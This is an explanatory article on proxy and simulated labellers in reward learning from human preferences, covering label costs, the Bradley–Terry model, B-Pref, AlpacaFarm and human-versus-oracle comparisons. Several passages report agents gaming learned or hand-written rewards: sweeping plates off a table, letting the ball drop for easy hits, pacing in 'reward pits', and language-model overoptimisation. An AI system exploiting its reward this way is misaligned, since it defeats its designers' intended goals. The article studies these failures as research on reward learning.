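# Proxy labellers in reward learning from human preferences: the case for and against

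## How a reward is learned from comparisons, and why human labels run short

Reinforcement learning from human preferences is a way of training an AI system when its makers cannot write what they want as a formula. People look at two examples of the system's behaviour and choose the better one. A neural network learns from many such choices to score behaviour, and the system is then trained to behave in ways that score higher. Researchers have used the method to teach a simulated robot to do backflips, and AI companies use it to turn language models that continue a text into assistants that answer questions.

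Reward learning from human preferences uses preference labels, which record which of two behaviours somebody judged better, or that the two were equally good. Collecting labels from people is slow and costs money, so most research and much commercial practice relies at least partly on proxy labellers, which are programs, simulated people or other AI models that produce the labels automatically. The problems this can cause depend on how the method turns labels into a reward and the reward into behaviour.

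### Rewards written by hand

At each step in reinforcement learning, an agent receives an observation from its environment, such as the screen of a video game or the joint positions of a robot, and takes an action. The environment then returns a number, called the reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, which is now usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy over many attempts to increase the total reward.

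A video game's score can serve as the reward, but most tasks have no score, so an engineer has to invent a reward function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that is to clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward has to be some function of the robot's sensor readings, but it is far from clear which one. An engineer can write a simple function that comes close, but the agent will then often find behaviour that earns a high reward without doing what the engineer wanted. For example, if the robot is rewarded for each object that disappears from the camera's view of the table, it can get the same reward by sweeping the plates on to the floor. The intended goal, meaning what the people commissioning the system want whether or not any formula expresses it, was a clean table and unbroken plates.

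An agent can learn from demonstrations instead, but somebody has to be able to give them, which is hard when the robot has many joints and a body nothing like a human one. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) also point out in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* that an agent that only imitates cannot go far beyond its demonstrator. Comparisons are easier for people to give, because they only need to recognise the better of two attempts.

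A person also can't reward the agent directly throughout training. Modern reinforcement learning needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and nobody can afford to pay a person to judge all of it. Christiano and colleagues therefore had a person judge less than 1% of what the agent did, and trained a network, called the reward model, to estimate the rewards for the rest.

### The loop

The policy begins by acting more or less at random. The system records what happens and cuts segments of one to two seconds from the recording. A person watches two segments and says that the first is better, that the second is better, that they are equally good, or that they can't be compared. The system discards pairs that can't be compared. It stores each remaining pair with two weights, written μ, which are 1 for the preferred segment and 0 for the other, or 0.5 each for a tie.

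The reward model is then refit to all the labels collected so far. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy, using the reward model's predictions in place of the environment's rewards. As the policy's behaviour changes, it produces new segments for the person to judge. In practice these processes run asynchronously, and the rate at which the person answers queries falls over time, roughly halving each time the elapsed training time doubles.

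To choose which pairs people should label, Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different samples of the existing labels. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and asked people to compare the pairs on which the models disagreed most. They called this method a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. Ibarz and colleagues tried the same idea, saw no gain, and went back to random pairs.

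The reward model needs new labels throughout the policy's training. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all the labels at the start, their agent in the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and repeated the same rally endlessly. The early labels covered only a beginner's play, so the reward model had not been trained on the situations a better player reaches.

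### From labels to numbers

A label is a choice and a reward is a number. The bridge between them is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Write $R_1$ for the sum of the predicted rewards over all the steps of the first segment, and $R_2$ for the same sum over the second. The predicted probability that the labeller prefers the first is

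$$\hat P[1 \succ 2] = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}$$

Chess ratings work on the same principle, in that the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds that one beats the other. If the summed rewards are 2 and 1, the formula gives $e^2/(e^2 + e^1)$, or 73%, for the first segment. Equal sums would give 50%, and a gap of 3 would give 95%.

Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters so that these predicted probabilities match the actual labels as well as possible. The measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy loss, summed over every labelled pair:

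$$\text{loss} = -\sum \Big( \mu(1)\,\log \hat P[1 \succ 2] + \mu(2)\,\log \hat P[2 \succ 1] \Big)$$

In the example, if the label favours the first segment, the loss is $-\log 0.73$, or about 0.31. If it favours the second, the loss is about 1.31, and training pushes the two sums towards each other, or past each other if enough labels from similar pairs agree. The intended goal does not appear in the loss, so the reward model learns about it only through the labels.

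People sometimes choose the wrong option even when the right one is obvious. The plain formula doesn't allow for this, because its predicted chance of a contrary label falls towards zero as the gap between the two sums grows. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a labeller answers at random a tenth of the time. The 73% in the example becomes 0.9 × 73% + 0.1 × 50%, which is 71%. The adjustment matters little for close pairs but a good deal for lopsided ones. If the sums differ by 10 and a labeller presses the wrong key, the plain formula gives a loss of about 10 for that one label, and training will distort the reward model to reduce it. With the allowance for error, the loss for one label never exceeds 3.

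The formula depends only on the difference $R_1 - R_2$, so comparisons cannot determine the reward's absolute level. Sums of 102 and 101 fit the labels exactly as well as sums of 2 and 1. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) conclude in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that a learned reward is meaningful only through the comparisons and rankings it implies. Experimenters usually rescale the learned reward to a fixed average and spread before training the policy on it.

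### The version for language models

When the policy is a language model, it receives a prompt, $x$, and its action is the whole response, $y$. Training usually starts from a model that has already learned to imitate good answers written by people. This model produces pairs of responses, and labellers say which of each pair is better. A reward model learns from these comparisons to give each response a score, $r(x, y)$. It uses the same Bradley–Terry formula, but with one score per response instead of a sum over steps. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce responses that score higher.

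An unrestrained policy would drift towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate. So developers keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and charge the trained policy $\pi$ for moving away from it:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the reference policy, averaged over the trained policy's responses. It is zero if the two policies are identical. The constant β sets how much the divergence counts against the reward.

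Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, equally likely under the reference policy, with rewards 2 and 1. The policy that maximises the objective multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that they sum to one. It gives the higher-reward response 52% of the time when β is 10, 73% when β is 1, and 98% when β is 0.25. A low β is therefore useful if the difference in reward reflects what people want, but if the difference comes from a labeller's mistake, the model will reproduce that mistake almost every time.

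This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people supply the labels, and RLAIF when an AI model does. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a popular shortcut that trains the policy directly on the labels, without a separate reward model, while still keeping it close to a reference policy. DPO needs preference labels just as much as RLHF and RLAIF do.

### What a human label costs

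In the 2017 experiments, contractors took three to five seconds on an average comparison, and a single task needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on nine Atari games using up to 6,800 labels per game, each comparing two clips of about 1.7 seconds. The agents practised for 50 million steps, or more than 900 hours of play, while the clips in 6,800 pairs total a little over six hours.

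So the agent gets very little information about what people want. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that each person can provide a few hundred bits per hour. Simple arithmetic supports this, since a straight choice between two clips carries at most one bit, and a person who spends five seconds on each choice therefore provides at most 720 bits per hour.

Even so, the cost in 2017 was modest. Christiano and colleagues estimated that one Atari run took about $25 of computing, for a day on a rented machine, and about $36 of labour, for five hours at the US minimum wage. Because computing already cost about as much as labour, they thought there was little left to gain from methods that need fewer labels.

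That conclusion holds less well now, mainly because labellers compare language model responses that may take minutes to read, rather than two-second clips.

- In *PERSONAJUDGE* territory, where the aim is to simulate the judgments of particular individuals, a simple verdict on a conversation took 56 to 57 seconds of active work, as *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) records.
- Annotators who had to rank two long answers to deliberately difficult questions about a source document averaged 419 seconds, according to CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*. That is roughly a hundred times as long as a 2017 contractor spent on a pair of clips.

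The price of a human label varies with the task and the annotator. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to build reward models, trained annotators took between ten seconds and five minutes per pair, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, and the work lasted about nine months. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) divide the crowdworker bill for an earlier dataset by its size to estimate that commissioning such data again would cost $1.30 to $1.55 per example, counting only labour. They put the cost of an example that AI models generate and label at one or two cents.

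Experts cost more. For *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 practising lawyers made 1,530 pairwise comparisons of AI-drafted legal work, taking a median of 1.92 minutes each. The study values the time of lawyers recruited through a data company at $125 an hour and that of attorneys at large firms at $1,000 an hour, so a median comparison is worth about $4 or $32. These values are imputed, since some of the lawyers worked for free. At these rates, 10,000 such labels would take 320 hours and cost $40,000 or $320,000.

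Human labels are also hard to buy in bulk. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert gives the example of a smaller vendor contract that costs about $500,000 for six weeks of deliveries, and buyers should expect to discard a good part of the early batches. They need to book in-demand work, such as mathematics and coding, weeks ahead. Labels are most useful when the responses come from the model being trained or a close relative of it, so a team that falls behind schedule may pay for labels on a model it has already moved on from. According to Lambert, many new teams skip human data and use AI feedback or someone else's reward model.

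The balance between labelling and computing costs seems to have shifted since the 2017 figures of $36 and $25. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, ddkang estimates that the total cost of data labelling for leading models released in 2024 was about 3.1 times the marginal cost of the computing that trained them. The estimate covers all kinds of human-annotated data, not just preference labels, and relies on market estimates, so it is only roughly comparable with the 2017 figures.

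Research also increases the need for labels, because experiments are repeated under many conditions. Ibarz and colleagues compared three ways of learning from preferences, each with four amounts of labelling, on nine games, with three runs of each combination. That makes 324 training runs and, by a rough count, a million labels. At three to five seconds per label, people would have needed some 900 to 1,500 hours to supply them for this one paper. In most of these runs, a program supplied the labels by reading the game's own score.

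### Two uses of a proxy

That program stood in for people in an experiment. A proxy labeller in this role succeeds if the experiment comes out as it would have with people, and nobody needs the trained policy afterwards. A proxy labeller can also provide the training signal for a system that people will use, and then its mistakes affect that system. Success in one role is weak evidence of success in the other. A program that reads the score works only where somebody already has a reward function, and researchers ask people to compare behaviours because nobody has one for most tasks. Labellers that compute their answers from a known reward function are simulated labellers, and a simulated labeller that never errs is an oracle. A model labeller is a language model, or a vision-language model that also takes in images, prompted to judge. It needs no reward function and can serve in either role.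 Some labels come from a rule. For example, Ibarz and colleagues automatically ranked clips of an expert's play above clips of the agent's first attempts, recorded when it had only learned to imitate that expert. A rule can also rank a correct answer to a mathematics problem above an incorrect one. Other labels come from a model fitted to a small number of human labels, which then labels the remaining pairs.

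## Simulated labellers computed from a known reward function

The simplest simulated labeller is the oracle. It takes two segments of equal length, adds up the benchmark's reward over each, and picks the segment with the larger sum. The agent does not see this reward. If the first segment earns 31 points and the second 30, the oracle always picks the first.

An oracle answers at once and costs almost nothing. Other laboratories can rerun an experiment and get the same label for the same pair. Experimenters can also use the known reward to score the policy trained on the labels. They divide this score by that of a policy trained directly on the benchmark's reward to get the normalised return. A value of 1 means that the two policies scored equally well. Human labels don't allow this check, because nobody has access to the reward function, if there is one, behind a person's choices.

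Anybody who has the reward function that an oracle needs can train the policy on it directly, so oracle experiments measure how well an algorithm recovers a reward on tasks where the algorithm isn't needed. Whether the results carry over to other tasks depends partly on how closely people's answers resemble the oracle's.

### Labellers with deliberate faults

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for learning from preferences, objected that real people are not perfectly rational. They wrote a program, SimTeacher, that computes labels from the known reward but can make several kinds of error. Given two segments, it works through these steps:

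1. It adds up the reward over each segment. If even the larger sum falls below a threshold, $\delta_{\text{skip}}$, it discards the pair, as a person might if neither clip showed the desired behaviour.
2. If the two sums differ by less than a second threshold, $\delta_{\text{equal}}$, it labels the pair a tie.
3. Otherwise it picks one of the segments at random, using the probability below.
4. With probability $\epsilon$, it then reverses its choice, as a person does by pressing the wrong key.

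The probability in step 3 is

$$P[1 \succ 2] = \frac{\exp\big(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r_t^{1}\big)}{\exp\big(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r_t^{1}\big) + \exp\big(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r_t^{2}\big)}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in a segment and $r_t^{1}$ is the known reward at step $t$ of the first segment. The rationality constant β sets how reliably the larger sum wins. At zero the choice is a coin toss, and as β grows without limit the program always picks the larger sum. The discount γ imitates a viewer who remembers the end of a clip best. At γ = 1 every step counts equally. At γ = 0.9 each step counts 10% less than the one after it, so in a segment of 50 steps the last ten carry about two-thirds of the weight and the first step hardly any. With β and γ both at 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula, with the known reward in place of the learned one.

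Rewards differ in scale from task to task, so B-Pref sets its thresholds at a tenth of the current policy's average total reward per segment. If the policy earns 600 points in a 1,000-step episode, it averages 30 points per 50-step segment, so each threshold is 3. The thresholds rise as the policy improves.

B-Pref has six of these simulated labellers, which it calls teachers. One is the oracle, and each of the other five differs from it in one setting. The last column shows how each teacher would label a pair with sums of 31 and 30 if the threshold were 3.

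| Teacher | Setting | Label for sums of 31 and 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | β → ∞, γ = 1, ε = 0, both thresholds 0 | First segment |
| Stoc | β = 1 | First segment, 73% of the time |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | First segment, 90% of the time |
| Skip | $\delta_{\text{skip}}$ above 0 | First segment (Skip discards a pair only if both sums are below 3) |
| Equal | $\delta_{\text{equal}}$ above 0 | Tie |
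| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | Whichever segment has the larger discounted sum, which depends mostly on its last steps |

The Stoc teacher's error rate depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten would leave the task unchanged but raise the 73% in the table to more than 99.9%. A labeller with the same β can therefore make many errors on one benchmark and almost none on another.

Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms on four simulated tasks. In two, a two-legged or four-legged body learns to walk, and in the others a robot arm presses a button or sweeps an object into a hole. PrefPPO is an updated version of the method of Christiano and colleagues. PEBBLE reuses all the agent's past experience, rescoring it whenever the reward model changes, and did better than PrefPPO on most of the tasks. Both algorithms did fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers, but often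 did badly with Mistake and Stoc. Reversing one label in ten was therefore enough to seriously harm performance. Lee and colleagues tried to limit the harm by training the reward model towards 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 1 and 0, much as Christiano and colleagues allowed for random answers, but this made little difference on the two-legged walker.

On Quadruped, the four-legged task, the Equal and Skip teachers were more useful than the Oracle. Ties probably helped because an oracle's label records which sum is larger but not by how much. It labels 31 against 30 the same way as 31 against 3, so the reward model learns to separate two nearly equal segments as if one were plainly better. A tie trains the model to predict similar sums for both segments.

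Researchers also use simulated labels to choose between designs. On Quadruped, asking about the pairs the reward model was least certain about led to better policies than asking about random pairs, even though the Equal teacher labelled more of the uncertain pairs as ties. Ibarz and colleagues had seen no gain from a similar method in Atari games, and Lee and colleagues also found that the effects of design choices vary by task.

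The teachers' settings are assumed rather than measured from people. Lee and colleagues concede that real behaviour may not match any single fault, and suggest combining several. Experimenters still use the scheme. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) simulates several users who weigh three features of a robot's behaviour differently, then adds B-Pref's kind of noise at two strengths, which alter 16% and 28% of the labels. Random reversals are as likely on an obvious pair as on a close one, whereas people probably make more mistakes when the difference is hard to see. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore introduces teachers whose errors depend on what the segments contain. In one example, a labeller overlooks a small but important difference because the football in the picture is barely visible.

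### Whether people add up rewards

All six teachers start from the rewards earned within the segment and then, in most cases, add a fault. People may judge in a different way altogether. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people look at how good the agent's decisions were. Their measure is regret, which is how much total reward the agent gave up by not acting optimally:

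$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_{t} \big[ V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t) \big]$$

$V^*(s_t)$ is the total reward an agent can expect if it acts optimally from its current situation, $s_t$. $Q^*(s_t, a_t)$ is the total it can expect if it first takes the action $a_t$ and acts optimally after that. Regret is zero for an optimal action and positive for any worse one. The probability that a person prefers the first segment is $1/(1 + e^{-(\text{regret}_2 - \text{regret}_1)})$, so the person is more likely to prefer the segment with less regret. If the task involves no chance, a segment's regret is the value of its starting situation, minus the rewards earned, minus the value of its final situation.

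Suppose every step in a task earns −1 until the agent reaches a goal. Two segments begin five steps from the goal, where the best possible total is −5. In the first, the agent takes two steps towards the goal. It earns −2 and ends where the best possible total is −3, so its regret is −5 + 2 + 3 = 0. In the second, it takes two steps away from the goal. It also earns −2 but ends where the best possible total is −7, so its regret is −5 + 2 + 7 = 4. The segments have the same summed reward, but the regret model predicts that people will prefer the first 98% of the time.

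The two models can also predict opposite preferences. Knox and colleagues describe one car that is speeding towards a brick wall but has not yet lost any points, and another that avoids a crash but loses points for a scrape. An oracle prefers the first car because it has lost fewer points.

There is also a mathematical objection, which applies even with unlimited labels. Suppose an agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble with equal chances of winning and losing, where a loss is worth −10. The agent should gamble if a win is worth 11, because the gamble is then worth 0.5 on average, but not if a win is worth 9, because the average is then −0.5. In both cases, an oracle that compares single outcomes ranks a win above the safe result and the safe result above a loss. Its labels are the same, so no algorithm can learn from them which action is right. Labels based on regret would differ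 between the two cases.

To test the models on people, Knox and colleagues recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and taught them to steer a delivery van across a grid. The rewards were in dollars, and moving cost the van money, reaching its destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep lost $50. Each worker then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After removing workers who had misunderstood the task, the team had 1,812 labels from 50 people. Regret predicted these labels better than summed reward, but neither model predicted them well. The average loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for summed reward, compared with 0.69 for guessing. These losses mean that regret gave people's choices a typical probability of about 57%, summed reward 54% and guessing 50%.

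With about 180 human labels or more, both the regret model and the summed-reward model led to nearly optimal policies, but with between 18 and 90, the regret model did so more often. Knox and colleagues had collected a second batch of pairs purely to help the summed-reward model. Without those pairs, it did worse than a policy acting at random.

Regret also has a weakness, because people can judge it only if they know what the best behaviour would be. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) point out in *SP3O* that labellers often won't know this. Their alternative assumes that people judge a segment by adding its rewards to a rough estimate of how well the policy they are watching would do afterwards. This would still favour an agent moving towards its goal over one moving away. They also observe that most research on learning from preferences still assumes summed reward.

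How people judge depends partly on what they are told to do. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) trained some people to judge by summed reward and others by regret, and each group's labels moved close to the model it had learned. Rewording the question also brought labels closer to the intended model in some settings. The training did not carry over to a new task, possibly because it was too tiring. An experimenter can therefore make people label more like a simulated labeller, at least on the task they trained for.

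Other objections apply to both regret and summed reward. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, argue that a viewer's reaction to each moment depends on what came before, because memory is limited and the order of events matters. In one of their tasks, reaching a treasure has value only if the agent has already picked up a key. Because experiments with people are costly, they too tested their method with labels from oracles, in this case ones whose rewards depend on the past.

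People may also care about things that the benchmark's reward leaves out. For *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared segments of a robot's movement, with each segment's total reward shown above it. In some comparisons, most of them still preferred the segment with the lower total, because the higher-scoring one looked clumsy or indirect.

Comparing whole attempts instead of short clips can avoid the disagreement between the regret and summed-reward models. If two attempts start in the same situation, run to the end of the task and involve no chance, the difference in their regret equals the difference in their summed reward, so both models predict the same label. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates labels for whole attempts because summed-reward labels for short clips do not match human judgments. However, a label for a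 long attempt gives the reward model less information about which steps were good.

### Simulated people for language models

A chatbot's answer is usually a single action, so the disagreement over summed reward and regret largely disappears. But a request for advice has no game score from which to compute a label, so researchers who want a cheap substitute for human labellers have to build one, usually from another language model.

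Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, prompted OpenAI's GPT-4 and other language models to choose between pairs of responses. These are model labellers, but AlpacaFarm uses them for the usual purpose of simulated labellers, which is to find out which training methods work best so that developers can then apply those methods to human labels. The labels cost $6 per thousand, about a fiftieth of what crowdworkers charged.

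A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with the majority vote of three people on 65% of pairs, about as often as another person did (66%). But GPT-4 was far more consistent than people. Dubois and colleagues measured how often a labeller's answer differed from the majority of three answers from the same source, and found a rate of 0.35 for people and 0.10 for GPT-4. To imitate disagreement between annotators, they built a pool of 13 labellers from different models and prompts, which raised the rate to 0.26. To imitate annotators who contradict themselves, they also reversed a quarter of the labels at random during training. This raised the rate to 0.43, so the finished simulator was somewhat less consistent than people.

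When the team trained models on human labels, the models' quality rose at first and then fell, even as the reward model's scores kept climbing. Because of its added variability, the noisy pool reproduced this overoptimisation, while the single GPT-4 prompt did not. Researchers relying on the single prompt would have concluded that they could train for much longer than is safe with human labels. The difference had not shown up in label agreement.

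Dubois and colleagues then ranked a set of methods twice, training and judging them once with simulated labels and once with human ones. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. That figure includes ready-made systems, such as GPT-4 and an untuned base model, which are easy to rank because they differ widely in quality. Among the half-dozen models the team trained itself, the correlation was 0.94.

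The same simulator was bad for training models for people to use, because the noise that made it faithful also made its labels less useful as a training signal. Human judges compared the models' responses with those of an older OpenAI model, Davinci003. Before preference training, the model won 44% of the comparisons. It won 43% after training on the noisy pool's labels, 50% after training on labels from the single GPT-4 prompt, and 55% after training on human labels.

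In a more recent Google DeepMind study, *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) computed simulated labels from a learned reward. They used the scores of a reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, as the known reward. For each pair of responses, the simulator uses the Bradley–Terry formula to convert the two scores into the probability that one response is preferred, then draws a choice with that probability. The team used these choices to train a much smaller language model, with nine billion parameters. Their new algorithm matched a standard method's results at 200,000 choices with fewer than 20,000, and they project a thousandfold gain in data efficiency at a million choices.

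Asghari and colleagues expect the results to carry over to people because the simulator, like a person, is more complex than the model it trains. This argument is reasonable, but it is weaker evidence than AlpacaFarm's comparison with human labels. The same simulator labels the training data and evaluates the finished models, so the experiment measures how quickly an algorithm learns to produce responses that score well on the simulator. The simulator's random choices also follow the exact formula that the algorithm's reward model assumes, while people's inconsistencies may not follow it.

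### What researchers use to rank methods in 2026

Robotics researchers still rank new methods mainly by simulated labels. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a paper at one of the field's main conferences, Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared their method with eight others on eight simulated tasks, starting from only ten labelled pairs per task. They computed the labels from the benchmark's reward, which they describe as common practice. On the walking and hopping tasks, their method averaged 92.8 and the next best averaged 85.4.

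Even some critics of summed reward use simulated labellers. Hatgis-Kessell and Knox helped to propose the regret model, but *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) evaluates a new method on labels computed from known rewards, with and without random noise, and on labels from a language model. The tasks were setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to people with diabetes and driving on a motorway, where experiments with real people would be slow or dangerous.

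Luu and colleagues did use human labels in a test on a real robot arm, with five for lifting a banana and ten for opening a drawer. They also used them in one of the eight simulated tasks, in which a one-legged robot hops forward. Even large numbers of computed labels had remained ineffective there for the methods they were comparing, so they substituted human labels from an earlier study.

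## Human and simulated labellers compared in games and robot control

Researchers rarely train the same algorithm on human labels and on an oracle's labels and compare the policies. Three teams have done so in some detail for video games and simulated robots. In most tasks, human labels did about as well as an oracle's or somewhat worse, but in a few they did much better or much worse. All three teams scored the policies by the benchmark's reward, which the oracle also uses to choose its labels. A low score for human labels can therefore mean that people judged badly or that they wanted something the benchmark doesn't reward.

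### One run per task

Christiano and colleagues began with eight robotics tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They trained policies on 700 human labels, on 350, 700 and 1,400 oracle labels, and directly on the benchmark's reward. Contractors who did not know the algorithm labelled six tasks by following short instructions, and one of the researchers labelled the other two.

Depending on the task, a human label was between half as useful as an oracle label and equally useful. The exception was Ant, a task in which a four-legged robot learns to move. Human labels did significantly better than oracle labels there, apparently because labellers were instructed to prefer a robot that was standing upright. The benchmark's reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was cruder and helped the agent less.

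In seven Atari games, 5,500 human labels mostly did as well as 5,500 oracle labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 3,300 oracle labels. The team suggested several reasons for the shortfall, including mistakes and disagreement between contractors who labelled the same run. Contractors also worked at uneven rates, so their labels were concentrated in a few stages of training.

Qbert and Enduro stood out. In Qbert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colours. The agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In Enduro, a driving game, the agent trained on human labels did better than one trained on the game's own score. The player scores by overtaking, and an agent that acts at random hardly ever overtakes anybody, so the score gives it little to learn from. The contractors rewarded any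 progress towards overtaking. Giving credit for steps towards a goal is known as reward shaping.

Human labellers' advantage in Enduro seems to have depended on the algorithm. The 2017 algorithm explored poorly and scored zero with oracle labels, but human labellers made up for its poor exploration. Ibarz and colleagues later used a different algorithm and scored about 1,600 from oracle labels alone.

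The comparison on any single task is weak evidence, because each human result comes from one run and reinforcement learning runs vary a good deal by chance. The oracle results are averages of five runs in MuJoCo and three in Atari. On the hopping task, progress was irregular because one contractor departed from the labelling schedule.

A conference reviewer of Christiano and colleagues' paper was surprised that, in the robotics tasks, training on 1,400 oracle labels worked slightly better than training on the reward from which the oracle computed them. The reviewer expected the labels to do strictly worse, since they contain only part of the reward's information, and asked for more analysis. The team attributed the result to the reward model giving credit to whatever usually comes before a high reward, which makes the task easier to learn. If this is right, the benchmark's reward isn't always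 the best one to train on, even for a policy that the benchmark will score. Human labels could then produce a policy that scores higher on the benchmark than one trained on oracle labels.

### Reward pits

Ibarz and colleagues repeated the comparison in nine Atari games, first training each agent to imitate an expert player. Contractors supplied either 6,800 or 3,400 labels per game. Human labels were better than the oracle's only in Beamrider. They were about as good in most of the other games, but clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

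The team tried to find out why. An agent trained on human labels can score badly because the reward model fails to fit the labels, because the policy fails to earn the learned reward, because people press the wrong key, or because people want something other than a high score. To tell these causes apart, they plotted the learned reward against the game's score over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. If the reward model has learned the score, the plot is a straight line. The oracle's labels mostly produced nearly straight lines. The human labels did not in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, so the problem in those games was the labels themselves.

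Next, the team reversed some of the oracle's labels at random to see how much harm mistakes do. The contractors had mislabelled 5% to 10% of pairs. Errors at that rate made little difference in most games, although Lee and colleagues later found that reversing one label in ten did serious harm in simulated robot tasks. The contractors' error rate explained part of the shortfall in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player explores an underground maze and seldom scores. It did not explain the shortfall in Pong and Breakout, so people may have been rewarding something else in those games.

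In both games, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes benefited from letting the ball drop and getting an easy hit when play restarted. The 2017 instructions for Breakout had listed hitting the ball before breaking the blocks. In Montezuma's Revenge, people penalized the agent for dying, which the game's score does not do, and the agent became passive.

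The contractors also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, presumably hoping to lead it somewhere useful. These labels instead produced what the team calls reward pits, in which the agent gets stuck repeating the same fruitless behaviour.

A made-up example shows how a learned reward can trap an agent in repetitive behaviour. Suppose people prefer clips in which the character walks towards a distant door, and the reward model learns to give 1 point for each step towards the door and nothing for a step back. An agent that walks ten steps to the door earns 10 points, while one that steps forward and back 500 times earns 500. Each label was sensible, and nobody preferred pacing to opening the door. A 1.7-second clip is too short to show that the agent has been pacing for an hour. Subtracting a point for each step back would remove the incentive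 to pace, but the labellers would have to know to mark retreat down as strongly as they marked progress up, and nobody had told them how the labels would be used.

Ibarz and colleagues concluded that the oracle's labels were more effective than people's, but some of the difference came from how they ran the experiment. The oracle labelled new clips after every 100,000 steps of play, whereas the contractors labelled a batch about every six hours, or roughly every 1.2 million steps, so the human labels lagged behind the policy. There was again only one human run per condition. Breakout scores are also especially erratic, because they depend on whether the agent happens to discover that it can send the ball behind the wall of blocks. Human labels had failed in Qbert in 2017, but Qbert was not among the clear failures this time. People missed the difference between covering one tile and two in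 short clips, but the reward learned from their labels followed the score well over 1,000 steps.

### Fifty people per pair

The most thorough comparison is *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, by Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues at Apple (2024). They trained a simulated two-legged body to stand, walk and run. For each task, they trained policies on human labels, on oracle labels and directly on the benchmark's reward, with ten runs of each.

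Training lasted 500,000 steps. Each policy received 1,000 labelled pairs in ten rounds of 100. The first round came after 10,000 steps, and the others followed every 20,000 steps until step 190,000.

Fifty people judged each pair. They could choose either segment, call it a tie or say they couldn't tell. The most common answer became the label, unless it was "cannot tell", in which case the team dropped the pair. People labelled 200 pairs in each round, and each run used a different random selection of 100 of them. In all, 2,033 people in 46 countries gave about 280,000 answers.

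With this many votes, careless answers nearly cancel out. If each person has a 60% chance of preferring the better segment, a majority of 50 people will prefer it about nine times in ten. The human labels in this experiment were therefore much less noisy than those of a single contractor, but took about 50 times as much effort to collect.

The table gives normalised returns, averaged over the steps before and after the last round of labels.

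| Task | Human labels, before | Oracle labels, before | Human labels, after | Oracle labels, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Policies trained on human labels and on the oracle's labels performed almost equally well up to the last round. Afterwards, those trained on the oracle's labels did better in all three tasks. The difference was largest for standing, where the policies trained on human labels hardly improved. The standard deviations between runs for these later results were only 0.03 to 0.05, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences in standing and walking, but could more easily explain the one in running. All ten runs used the same pool of human labels, so they show less about what would happen with a different group of labellers.

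From the second round on, the human and oracle labels covered different pairs because the policies had begun to behave differently. Metcalf and colleagues therefore also compared the labels from the first round alone. The agent had not yet received information about any task, so the same 200 pairs could serve for standing, walking and running. People rejected 27 pairs. The oracle labelled the remaining 173, and the team trained policies for 20,000 steps on each set of labels.

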